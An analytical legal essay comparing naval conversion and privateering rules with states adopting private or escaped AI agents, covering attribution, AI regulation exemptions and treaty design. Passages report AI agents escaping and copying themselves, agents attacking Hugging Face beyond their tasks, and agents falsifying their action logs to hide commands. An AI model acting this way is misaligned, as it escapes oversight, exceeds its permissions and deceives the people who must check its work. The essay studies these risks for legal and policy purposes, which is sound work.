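The White House had meanwhile chosen another way to use private hackers. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 sets up a programme in which companies act against foreign cybercriminals as agents of the government. Two directors, one from the justice side and one from homeland security, must approve each action, and a company may have to post a bond of at least a million dollars. As Hardy notes, the memorandum does not mention letters of marque or prize and offers companies no apparent financial incentive. It relies on a law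 enforcement exception in the American statute against computer intrusion, and no court has yet decided whether that exception covers private contractors.

CNN called the participants "cyber privateers" anyway. The label suits the bills better than the memorandum, under which companies would need permission for each action and have no stated share in the proceeds. The administration still wanted private skill, but sought it through contracts and official approval, much as Spain in 1898 preferred auxiliary cruisers to letters of marque.

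Demand for private warships has been weak even where there were enemies to fight. During the campaign against Somali pirates in the 2000s, the security company Blackwater offered its ship *McArthur* for hire as a patrol vessel. The Center for Maritime Strategy reports that NATO, the European Union and the American authorities turned it down.

### The requisitioned ships of 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory 8,000 miles from Britain, on 2 April 1982. Two days later the British government issued an order that let ministers requisition any British ship, wherever it was. Within seven weeks Britain had sent 28,000 men and more than 100 ships. The merchant ships, which eventually outnumbered the warships, carried troops, fuel, food, ammunition and aircraft. Chadwick's *Merchant Ship ‘Conversion’ in Warfare* compares this operation with the conditions of 1907.

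The best known was the Cunard liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* (*QE2*), which the government requisitioned on 3 May. Workers at Southampton cut away part of the superstructure to fit two helicopter pads and added a thousand camp beds so the ship could carry 3,150 soldiers. About 650 of the crew volunteered. The master, Peter Jackson, was a civilian and, unlike most Cunard officers, did not belong to the naval reserve. A Royal Navy captain and a small naval party came aboard, but Jackson remained in command.

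The ship met some of the 1907 conditions but not others. A declaration of active service put everyone on board under the Naval Discipline Act, which satisfied Article 4. An admiral had overall control of the operation and the British government accepted responsibility for it, which largely satisfied Article 1. But Jackson held no naval commission, and the liner flew the Red Ensign of the merchant service throughout. Only a few requisitioned trawlers became commissioned vessels and flew the navy's White Ensign.

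No treaty required Britain to go further. Argentina had signed Hague Convention VII but never ratified it, so under the general participation clause the convention did not apply between the two countries. The *QE2* also didn't need a warship's rights, because it was not going to stop or capture anyone. Its job was closer to that of the steamers that carried coal and prisoners for the *Karlsruhe* in 1914.

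Chadwick argues that the gap between requisition and formal conversion nevertheless created unnecessary risks. The *QE2* was a lawful target because it carried troops, and its departure had been on television across Europe. Argentina is said to have used a Boeing 707 to look for it. The crew blacked out the windows after Ascension Island and sailed through fields of icebergs near South Georgia with the radar off. Yet the ship's flag marked it as an ordinary merchant ship with a civilian crew. An enemy could have called this a pretence of civilian status, which the law of war treats as perfidy, and questioned whether the crew were lawful combatants.

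This argument is stronger on capture than on attack. A White Ensign would not have protected the *QE2* from a missile, since an enemy may attack a warship on sight. Under the American manual of 1955, naval auxiliaries were already open to attack on the same terms as warships. Argentine aircraft struck the requisitioned container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* on 25 May, while it was carrying helicopters for the British force, and it sank. It would have been just as valuable a target with a naval captain in place of its civilian master.

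Conversion could have helped if an Argentine ship had captured the *QE2*, or if its crew had joined in the fighting. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 already gave captured merchant seamen the protection of prisoners of war, unless other rules treated them better. But a civilian who fires a machine gun at an aircraft may have to argue self-defence, which a naval rating does not. The government was putting civilians in that position by order, and commissioning the ship would have been an easy precaution.

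Britain had practical reasons to avoid it. A requisitioned liner could be at sea in little more than a week, under a master who knew how to handle it. The *QE2* landed its troops on 28 May, came home on 11 June with nearly 700 survivors from other ships, and was cruising again by 15 August.

Chadwick also accepts that later law has made the formalities less important. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a non-binding but influential restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, does not cover the conversion of merchant ships. It defines an auxiliary vessel as one that the armed forces own or exclusively control and that is on government non-commercial service for the time being. Under the manual, a ship's treatment depends on what it is doing. Merchant ships are civilian objects unless their use, location or purpose makes them military objectives, while auxiliaries are treated as targets.

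This works well enough for ships that only carry supplies, but a merchant ship that carries missiles again raises the older question of who may attack.

### Missiles in shipping containers

A launcher for missiles or drones can fit inside an ordinary shipping container that looks from outside like the hundreds stacked around it. A navy can therefore arm a cargo ship without the visible work on decks and gun mountings that gave away some German liners before 1914.

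Iran's Revolutionary Guards have rebuilt container ships for their own naval arm, including the *Shahid Bagheri*, which entered service as a drone carrier in February 2025. In December 2025, photographs from a Shanghai shipyard appeared to show containerised missile launchers on the deck of a Chinese cargo ship. The Iranian ship openly joined an armed service, but the photographs cannot show whether the Chinese navy had commissioned the cargo ship, planned to do so, or was only testing equipment.

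A ship's original purpose does not affect its legal status, so a cargo ship is a warship if a government gives it naval marks, a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew. Iran's case also shows why the 1982 wording is useful. The Guards' naval arm is separate from Iran's regular navy, so a critic could dispute whether its ships belong to the "naval forces" and its officers are in the "Navy List" of the 1958 text. They fit much more easily under "armed forces" and "the appropriate service list", although Iran has signed but not ratified the 1982 convention.

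A cargo ship that the navy controls but has not commissioned is probably an auxiliary. The enemy may sink it, but it may not carry out attacks itself, because under the American manual only warships and military aircraft may exercise belligerent rights at sea. If it launched a missile, its own government would be breaking that rule.

The hardest case to police is a ship that keeps trading under its merchant flag with missile launchers hidden among the cargo. It could not claim to be defensively armed in the 1913 sense, because long-range missiles are made for attack, while the guns of 1913 were mounted at the stern, which at least suggested that they were for use while fleeing. The 1955 manual allowed a navy to sink an armed merchant ship without warning if it had reason to believe that the arms were for offensive use, and a container full of anti-ship missiles would meet that test once discovered.

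Navies might reply that a warship may lawfully fly a false flag until it opens fire, as the German raiders did. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats pretending to be a civilian as perfidy, but it does not change the existing rules on flags at sea, so a commissioned raider can still make this argument.

The rule that a warship must show its true flag before attacking is poorly suited to missiles. The captain of the *Kormoran* claimed to have raised his ensign in sight of the ship he was about to fight. A crew 200 miles away cannot see the attacker's flag, so raising it just before firing does not give them the notice the rule was meant to provide. The rule could still help people near the launching ship, such as the crew of a neutral vessel.

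Containers also make the gaps in the 1907 rules more serious. A ship could take launchers aboard from another vessel in mid-ocean, act as a warship for a day, and hand them back before it next entered port. The Austrian delegate wanted to prevent such rapid changes of status, but no treaty forbids them. Some of the harm would fall on honest traders. The *San Remo Manual* requires a commander to take all feasible steps to identify a target, but a commander who has already lost a ship to a missile from a container will be more likely to see the containers on the next cargo ship as a threat.

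### Commanders and crews ashore

By definition, a warship must be under the command of an officer and "manned by a crew", which implies that there are people aboard. Since 2022 Ukraine has attacked Russian warships in the Black Sea with small boats that carry explosives and have nobody aboard.

The definition of a warship may not matter for these boats. An operator on shore steers the boat into its target, and the boat is destroyed. It is reasonable to treat it as a weapon, like a torpedo, which does not need a commanding officer. The 1955 manual defines vessels as objects that states use, or may use, as a means of transportation, and these boats carry only their own explosive charge. Whether the attack is lawful depends on who launched it and what it hit.

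A larger uncrewed vessel that patrols for weeks, carries missiles and returns to port is much more like a ship. Whether it can be a warship depends on how one reads "manned by a crew".

On a literal reading, a ship with nobody on board cannot meet the requirement of a crew under discipline. The drafters of 1907 had in mind liners with stokers and gunners aboard, and a "manned" ship ordinarily means one with people on it. A lawyer who wants clear lines would add that the conditions are supposed to be visible from outside, and that a boarding party cannot learn anything about discipline from a ship with no crew or captain to question.

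The more flexible reading relies on the fact that neither treaty's definition of a warship contains the words "on board". An officer can command a vessel from a control room, his name can be in the service list, and the operators beside him can be under military law. The state would still be in charge and named people would still answer for the ship, which is all that separated a naval vessel from a privateer. Aircraft are a good precedent. The manual of 1955 also required military aircraft to have a commander and a disciplined crew, in almost the same words, yet air forces have flown uncrewed aircraft for decades and treated them as military aircraft.

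I think the flexible reading is better where people ashore really control the vessel, because it preserves the purpose of the 1907 rules and departs only slightly from their wording. It becomes harder to defend as the vessel does more for itself. If the operators only set a patrol area and the software decides when to fire, the vessel still formally has a commander, but it is much less clear what the crew's discipline contributes.

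Even if a state lost this argument, its vessel would keep some official status. The *San Remo Manual*'s definition of an auxiliary doesn't mention a commander or crew, so an uncrewed vessel under the exclusive control of the armed forces would qualify. It could scout, carry supplies or relay signals. But as an auxiliary it could not lawfully attack, which is the purpose of the larger armed types.

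Even if a crewless vessel legally counted as a warship, it would be of little use for old-fashioned commerce raiding. Under the American manual, a warship searching a neutral merchant ship first sends an officer across by boat to examine the papers. Before sinking a prize, a captor must also do what it can for the safety of the passengers and crew. A vessel with no people or cabins can do neither. It could, however, order a liner to stop and escort it to a port where an officer was waiting, which the manual allows when a search at sea is impracticable.

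## What the law says today when a state adopts an AI agent as its own

No known treaty in force in December 2026 bans state-hosted AI agents, meaning private agents that a state licenses or tolerates. No known national law does either, although a full search of the world's statutes might find one.

The most relevant negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Governments discussed them in Geneva in November 2026 but agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the talks required unanimity. Any rules that result may be optional.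 Even a binding treaty might not cover an agent that copies documents or shuts down a network without physically harming anyone.

Some scientists and former politicians want broader limits, though their proposals are not law. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a September 2025 statement in which more than 200 people asked for international limits by the end of 2026 but did not specify them. Many of them had also signed an earlier statement that called for a ban on autonomous cyberattacks and on AI systems that copy themselves. Such a ban would forbid certain behaviour no matter who ran the system, whereas the Declaration of Paris forbade a class of actor.

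A government that takes over a private AI agent today therefore has no ban to evade, but the takeover makes the state responsible under international law for more of what the agent does. AI regulation may also stop applying to the agent.

### Whose act is it?

Attribution is the legal finding that an act counts as the act of a state. The standard rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law. Lawyers generally regard these articles as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty.

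A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attributing an act to a state does not make the act lawful.

Suppose a company in country A owns an AI agent that breaks into the computer systems of a port in country B and shuts the port down for a week. If A would have breached an obligation to B by doing this itself, whether A is responsible depends on its connection with the agent.

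| Who runs the agent | Article | Is the shutdown A's act? | What if the agent ignored its instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's military cyber command | 4 | Yes | Still yes, under Article 7 |
| A company with public powers under A's law | 5 | Yes, if it was using those powers | Still yes, under Article 7 |
| A company following an official's orders | 8 | Yes, if the orders covered the shutdown | Doubtful |
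| A company that A merely tolerates | None | No | No |
| A company whose act A later claims as its own | 11 | Yes, as far as A claims it | Yes, if A claims it anyway |

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that it therefore covers attacks by systems that a military cyber command runs, whether a person or a machine carries them out. They are right, but the agent itself is not the organ. The Commission had in mind officials, departments and other bodies, and the software is only a tool that one of them uses. A decree that called the agent a state asset would therefore matter less than which body was running it.

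B can treat a body as an organ of A if A's own law calls it one. Even without that label, A cannot avoid responsibility for a body that acts as a state organ in practice by denying that it is one. A converted merchant ship, by contrast, had to meet the six conditions of 1907 before its new status brought it any rights.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that exercise public authority under the state's law. In the Commission's example, a state is responsible for how a railway company uses the police powers it has been granted, but not for how it sells tickets. The law must grant the public power specifically, so a general right of self-defence for all citizens is not enough.

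The holder of a cyber letter of marque under Senator Mike Lee's bill of July 2026 would probably fall under Article 5, because the licence would let a private company do abroad what normally only a government may do. The United States would then be responsible for what its "digital privateers" did, even though they were not part of any government body.

Article 7 covers organs and Article 5 bodies that exceed their authority. Suppose the cyber command had told the agent only to map the port's network, and the agent shut the port down anyway. The shutdown would still be A's act. The leading case, *Caire*, concerned two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. A state is not responsible for what its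 officials do as private individuals, but this exception would hardly help A because an AI agent has no private capacity in which to act. A might have a defence if an outsider had hijacked the agent.

The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose is weaker than existing law on this point. It makes a state responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". Article 7 also makes a state responsible when its own organs go beyond those parameters, which is probably the protection a victim of a malfunctioning agent would need most.

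### Orders and support

If the company remains private, its conduct counts as the state's under Article 8 when it acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the act that did the harm.

The main precedent is the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. That would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of overall control. Nayak and colleagues write that the Commission adopted the stricter test, but the Commission's commentary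 distinguishes *Tadić* as a case about individual criminal responsibility and leaves the degree of control to the facts of each case.

If an official told the company to shut down the port, the shutdown is A's act. If A paid for the computers and supplied a list of possible targets, but the agent chose the port itself, *Nicaragua* suggests that A is responsible only for its help. Before AI agents, a government that gave vague orders risked an imprecise result, but a capable agent can turn a general request into a precise attack with no further instructions for B to discover.

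Article 7 does not extend to companies covered only by Article 8. If a contractor's agent was ordered to map the port's network but shut it down instead, A could argue that the act had escaped its control. The same mistake would be A's act if the military were running the agent.

This could matter for the American programme of August 2026 that uses companies against foreign cybercriminals. Official approval of an action would be strong evidence that it was an act of the United States. It would be weaker evidence that anything else an AI tool did along the way was an act of the United States, unless the company counted as exercising public authority under Article 5.

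### Agents that a state tolerates and then claims

A state is not responsible for a private company's acts merely because the company is on its territory, but it may be responsible for failing to prevent them. In 1924 jurists advising the League of Nations applied this principle to political crimes against foreigners, saying that a state was responsible if it had neglected "all reasonable measures" to prevent the crime and bring the criminal to justice. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. States disagree about how strictly this duty binds them in computer operations, and the UN's version for cyberspace is a voluntary norm.

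Under the duty as the court described it, A would probably owe B nothing if it first learned of the agent from B's complaint and then stopped it promptly. If B sent A the server's address on the first day and A left the agent running for the rest of the week, B would have a good claim for the later damage. A licence would strengthen that claim, since A could hardly deny knowing about an agent it had approved.

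A would be in a worse position if its own cyber command had run the agent. The shutdown would be A's act from the start, so B would not have to show that A knew of the danger or neglected to deal with it. A's precautions would help it only if the obligation it broke was a duty to take care.

A state can become responsible for private acts by adopting them as its own, as Iran did in the Tehran hostage crisis. When militants seized the US embassy in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to maintain it. The International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation and the detention of the hostages acts of the Iranian state.

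The International Law Commission based Article 11 partly on this case. A state must clearly acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, either in words or by its behaviour. It can adopt only part of the conduct. A minister's praise for the attack on the port would not by itself make it A's act.

Taking over the agent would not necessarily make A responsible for the earlier attack. If A announces that the agent now belongs to its armed forces, A is responsible for what the agent does from then on. If A announces that it shut down the port, it adopts the earlier attack, and the Commission sees good reason to backdate responsibility if the adoption is unqualified. Russia's formal transfer of the *Peterburg* to its navy in October 1904 was like the first announcement, although Russia had defended the ship's earlier captures on other grounds.

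Adoption can create a breach where there was none. The company may have owed B nothing under international law, but once A adopts the attack, the test is whether the attack was consistent with A's own obligations.

Governments that want the benefit of an operation therefore have a reason not to claim it as their own. After a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, the Israeli foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government had been involved. The Commission thinks they may have been acting on Israel's instructions, and notes that a later adoption can settle such doubts. A state that openly claimed its AI agent's work would likewise spare its victim the hardest part of the case, which is linking the agent's acts to the state.

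### Official purposes in AI law

AI regulation gives governments the opposite incentive. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". Because the test is the system's purpose, the exclusion covers a private contractor running an agent only for the army, but not a government department using AI to assess welfare claims.

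If A were an EU member, the company's agent could begin as a commercial tool for testing network security, subject to any parts of the Act that covered such tools. If the armed forces then used it only for defence, the Act would no longer apply to that use, even if the company still owned and ran the agent. In this respect, changing the agent's legal status would be easier than converting a merchant ship was under the 1907 rules, because the state would not need to put an officer in charge or place the company's staff under military discipline.

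The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion of military and defence uses by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and the special character of defence policy. It adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework. The recital also covers the change back from military use, which the diplomats of 1907 left open. If someone uses a military system for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

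The argument from international law is only partly convincing. The law of armed conflict restricts what a military agent may attack, and the rules on attribution make the state responsible for the agent's conduct. But these rules do not replace the Act's routine duties of documentation and human oversight. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, but Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

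Critics have also objected to the wording. ECNL (2022), a European civil-society organisation, complained that neither the draft Act nor the EU treaty provisions it referred to defined "military purposes". The final text adds defence and national security to the exception. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. According to the essay, this difficulty, other laws and perhaps a future court ruling are likely to limit the exception. Until then, a government would have some room to choose the more convenient description of its agent's activity.

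The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the convention applies to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but leaves each state to decide how far to bind other companies. A private agent outside the convention could therefore come under it when a state adopts the agent as its own.

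Article 3 can still exclude such an agent from the convention. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these are consistent with applicable international law. The article also excludes national defence, which reflects the Council of Europe's founding statute. "Related to" is looser than the EU AI Act's "exclusively", so an agent with both security and civilian uses might be exempt more easily under the convention than under the Act.

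Computer Weekly reports complaints that the convention has loopholes and lacks enforcement mechanisms. According to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally-binding AI treaty*, the convention lets regulators ban or suspend certain AI applications. A government could use that power against private agents and still rely on the security clause for its own.

A government that moves an agent into national security work may escape regulation at home while taking on more responsibility abroad. The exemption at home follows from the use itself, but the responsibility abroad has little practical effect unless the injured state can prove who ran the agent.

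### Proof at three levels

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which separates the proof into three findings. A positive finding at one level does not imply one at the next.

At the technical level, investigators try to identify which state's system carried out the operation. They use forensic evidence such as reused code, the servers behind the attack and the timing of its steps. Several independent signs must point to the same state, because no single sign is enough.

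The operational level concerns who deployed the system. It requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated it. In the port example, B would need something like the cyber command's deployment order.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the authorising commander's personal criminal liability depends on whether they knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a higher bar in *Blaškić*, holding that knowing of some risk was not enough. An agent that acts within seconds may give its commander no warning.

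The paper applies these levels in hindsight to Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges; NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine; and Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China.

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Not met | Not met |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
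| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

This is the only known test, and the framework's own proponents carried it out. They describe legal attribution as eventually resolvable in two of the three cases, but their results leave the operational and command levels unproven in all three. Stuxnet and NotPetya followed fixed code, so they show little about how well the framework would work for an agent that chooses its own steps. The paper used language models to check its comparison of parliamentary committees, but not its attribution findings. Its companion paper on autonomous cyber weapons takes attribution as given and leaves an evidentiary standard to separate work.

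The operational level also requires more than Article 4 does. Under Article 4, B has to show that an organ of A ran the agent, and intercepted messages or a defector's testimony might show that without a deployment order. If a tribunal required the order itself, governments would benefit from keeping it secret.

Malik and colleagues suggest that governments should have to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a system. Someone outside the executive would then at least know about it. They examined bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the pair of US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and then only for some operations.

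Even the technical level may become harder to satisfy. Investigators often identify hacking groups by their habitual tools and methods, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these will converge as attackers adopt AI agents. The paper comes from a developer with a commercial interest in the subject, since it supplies a cybersecurity model to governments, but the concern is reasonable. If several governments and criminal groups used the same commercial agent, matching an attack to that agent would identify the product but not the customer who gave it the task.

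## Would official status defeat a ban on state-hosted AI agents?

Whether a government could escape a treaty ban on state-hosted AI agents by declaring its agents official would depend largely on what the treaty prohibited. It could prohibit a class of actor, certain conduct, or the hosting of agents that nobody controls.

| What the treaty forbids | Effect of declaring the agents official | Closest rule at sea |
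|---|---|---|
| Letting agents operate from a state's territory unless a state body runs them | The ban no longer covers them | The 1856 ban on privateering |
| Breaking into foreign computers or copying onto them, whoever runs the agent | None | The 1936 rule on sinking merchant ships |
| Hosting agents that nobody controls | The ban stops applying only if the state really takes control | The 1907 requirement of immediate control |

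A ban on a class of actor would probably be the easiest to negotiate, because every government could keep its own cyber force. But a government that wanted to keep a useful private agent could hand it to the army. The Declaration of Paris appealed to the naval powers for the same reason and left the same loophole.

A ban on conduct applies no matter who runs the agent, but if the treaty prohibited only "unauthorised" copying, the host government could authorise it. The treaty would have to require permission from the owner of the computer that the agent enters or copies itself onto. Even a well-drafted rule might be abandoned, as Germany abandoned the 1936 rule on submarines within weeks of going to war. Governments that spy on foreign computers would also want exceptions from the start.

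A ban on hosting uncontrolled agents would build on the duty of states to prevent harm from their territory. According to Just Security, a legal site, that duty arguably covers AI agents already. The ban would require a government to either take control of an uncontrolled agent or shut it down. A decree giving the agent official status would not be enough on its own.

### A thousand escaped agents

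Suppose 1,000 agents escape from the foreign company that developed them and copy themselves onto rented servers in country A. They pay the rent with money they earn online. They also break into a port's computers in country B and take shipping records. A's intelligence service finds the records useful, so A leaves the agents alone. When B invokes the ban, A's defence ministry issues a decree that makes all 1,000 part of its cyber force.

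The case is invented, but researchers have tested one part of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the experiment is poor evidence about escape from a well-guarded data centre.

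Hague Convention VII does not apply to software, but its six conditions are a useful test of whether A has taken over the agents or only renamed them.

| Condition of 1907 | What A would have to do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State authority, control and responsibility | Answer for the agents, direct their work and be able to stop every copy | A's officers, or outsiders with deep access |
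| 2. Marks of a warship | Give the agents a digital signature that identifies them as A's | Anyone to whom an agent presents it |
| 3. Commissioned commander on the officers' list | Put a named officer in charge and publish the name | Anyone with the list |
| 4. Crew under military discipline | Put the operators under military law and find an equivalent for the agents | Readers of A's statutes for the operators, only A for the agents |
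| 5. Laws and customs of war | Design, instruct and test the agents to obey them | Victims and investigators, after the event |
| 6. Entry in the list of warships | Publish the unit's existence and its signatures | Anyone, though outsiders could not count the agents |

A could appoint a commander and publish a list within a day. Australia's defence department already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and a record of every transfer of that accountability, according to Blycha and colleagues. B would learn from the list whom to blame, but not whether the agents followed the officer's orders.

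Control is the hardest condition to meet, and an incident in July 2026 showed how little control an owner can have over its agents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. It had built the models and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

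The 1,200 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, and many of them had received impossible tasks. Agents in a military unit might behave better. But A would start from a worse position than OpenAI, because it had not trained these agents and they had already escaped from one owner. To show immediate control, A would have to find every copy, set the agents' tasks, and demonstrate that they all stopped on command.

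An outsider would struggle to verify any of this. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and roughly $400,000 of free computing. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they described as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, because some agents had learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. The false entries METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones.

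The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. After incidents in its own security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Both companies cooperated in the search or ran it themselves, whereas B would be asking A to open a military network to foreigners.

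A digital signature could partly serve the purpose of a naval flag. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public register that holds a checking code for each entity. An agent would sign its actions with a matching secret key, and another computer could verify the signature in milliseconds. This would work well for an agent that wanted to be recognised. But A's agents would have no reason to sign a break-in, and a valid signature would prove only that an agent had the key. A raider at sea had to lower its false flag before it attacked, but an agent that steals records does its damage by copying them, so there is no later attack before which it would have to identify itself.

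The condition on discipline is awkward because the crew includes agents as well as A's human operators. A could put the operators under military law, but it could not court-martial an agent. Arbel and colleagues think the law could influence agents by taking away the money and computing power they need to pursue their goals. To penalize the right agent, A would first have to tell them apart. Threats against individual agents might not work well either. In the July incident, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

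A might have more success if the agents' developer had designed them to obey international law, an approach discussed in *Treaty-Following AI*. The design would have to affect what the agents did as well as what they knew. METR found that the agents in the July incident realised their activity was unethical and still took part.

If A could not stop its agents, it would fail the first condition, and the decree would not bring them within the law. But B would have great difficulty proving that A lacked control. A treaty that required B to prove it would therefore be almost as easy to evade as a ban on private agents, so it would be better to make A prove that it had control.

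### What B would lose and gain

B's shipping companies lose the same records whether the agents are private or official, just as a merchant lost the same cargo whether a privateer or a naval cruiser took it. The ban on privateering didn't cover the submarines that sank merchant ships in the world wars, because they belonged to regular navies. This suggests that if most serious cyberattacks come from regular state units, a ban on private agents will do little for the victims, even if no government relabels private agents as official.

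The decree would also take away some of the victims' remedies. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, California claims that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A victim in B could likewise try to sue a private company that ran A's agents. But once the agents belonged to A's armed forces, a foreign court would have to consider whether A had sovereign immunity.

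Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest a remedy for agents with no identifiable owner. Courts can arrest a merchant ship and sell it to pay a claim even if nobody can find or sue the owner. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. But foreign courts cannot arrest a warship, and A would presumably claim the same protection for its cyber force, which would put the escaped agents beyond the reach of this remedy.

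Naval history supports this worry about remedies. A prize court could order privateers to pay for an unlawful capture, but P&O had to bargain with the Russian government for years over the *Malacca*.

A would also find it easier to keep the agents' activities secret. METR could study the July incident because OpenAI invited it to. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing. A military cyber command would be unlikely to invite outside investigators. German raiders were secretive too, but their prisoners knew whose navy had captured them, whereas the port in B might never find out who had taken its records.

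However, the decree would make A responsible under existing law for what its cyber force did from then on. This would help if A admits to the agents' work. In 1904 Britain knew which government to press over the *Malacca* and had warships to back its demands. A weaker country might learn which government to complain to but still get no redress.

If A openly owns the agents, that should also help B deter attacks, provided A can call the agents off. In 1904 Russia's recall order was slow to reach its cruisers, but it worked. A could send its agents an order in a second, but they might ignore it. B's threats would then not protect the port, and B might retaliate against a government that couldn't stop the attacks.

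The argument that official status would end private profit is weaker, because the 1907 conditions did not rule it out. A could hire a company to run the agents and pay it by results, much as Prussia offered its volunteers a premium for each ship they sank. The escaped agents have no owner to enrich, but A might let them keep earning money so that it doesn't have to pay for their servers.

Much therefore depends on why A wants the agents to be official. B gains something if A is willing to acknowledge them publicly and able to stop them, but if A wants immunity and secrecy, B is worse off than when the agents were private.

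### How agents differ from ships

Agents are much harder to count than ships, since a ship remained one ship whatever its owner called it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Some of these no longer exist by the time investigators arrive, so it is not obvious how many AI actors took part. A's "1,000 agents" might likewise be one program running 1,000 times, and there might be 1,400 the next day.

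Converting a ship took time and left evidence, and a British admiral caught the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* while it was being converted. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a customer's network can use the same skills to attack someone else's. A could convert such an agent from anywhere just by changing its instructions, and an inspector would find nothing like a gun mounting.

A captain also decided for himself whether to stop a ship or sink it. An officer in charge of 1,000 fast-moving agents would see only a fraction of their decisions. In the July incident, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. No one at OpenAI had set up this chain of command. As with a crewless vessel, whether the commander actually directs the agents matters more than how far he is from them.

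Agents still depend on computers and electricity, much as steamers depended on coal. Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy of an agent's software can do nothing without computing power to run it. A treaty could require data centres to turn away certain agents, as British colonies refused coal to Russia's Volunteer ships. Such a rule would not help much if A supplied the computers itself, and it may become less effective as models shrink. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers expected that by the end of 2026, models small enough to run on everyday connected devices would be able to copy themselves.

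On balance, the comparison with ships understates the problem, because a state can relabel an agent more easily than it can convert a liner, and it is also harder to be sure that anyone commands the agent.

### Drafting rules from naval experience

The disputes of 1904 to 1914 produced several ideas for limiting the conversion of merchant ships. Governments rejected most of them, but each has a possible counterpart for AI agents.

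| Rule for agents | Model at sea | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents already on a register may become official | Grey's peacetime list | Rivals learn what a state has | Escaped agents do not register |
| Conversion only at a fixed place | British proposal of 1907 | The agents must stop work and move | Copies may remain elsewhere |
| No change back to private status | Austro-Hungarian proposal of 1907 | Useful software stays in military hands | An identical copy can remain in private use |
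| Public notice before the first operation | Article 6 of 1907, with a deadline | The state loses surprise and deniability | Outsiders cannot check the number |
| Loss of official status on breach | Article 1 of 1907 | The state loses legal protection for its agents | The state may disown them |

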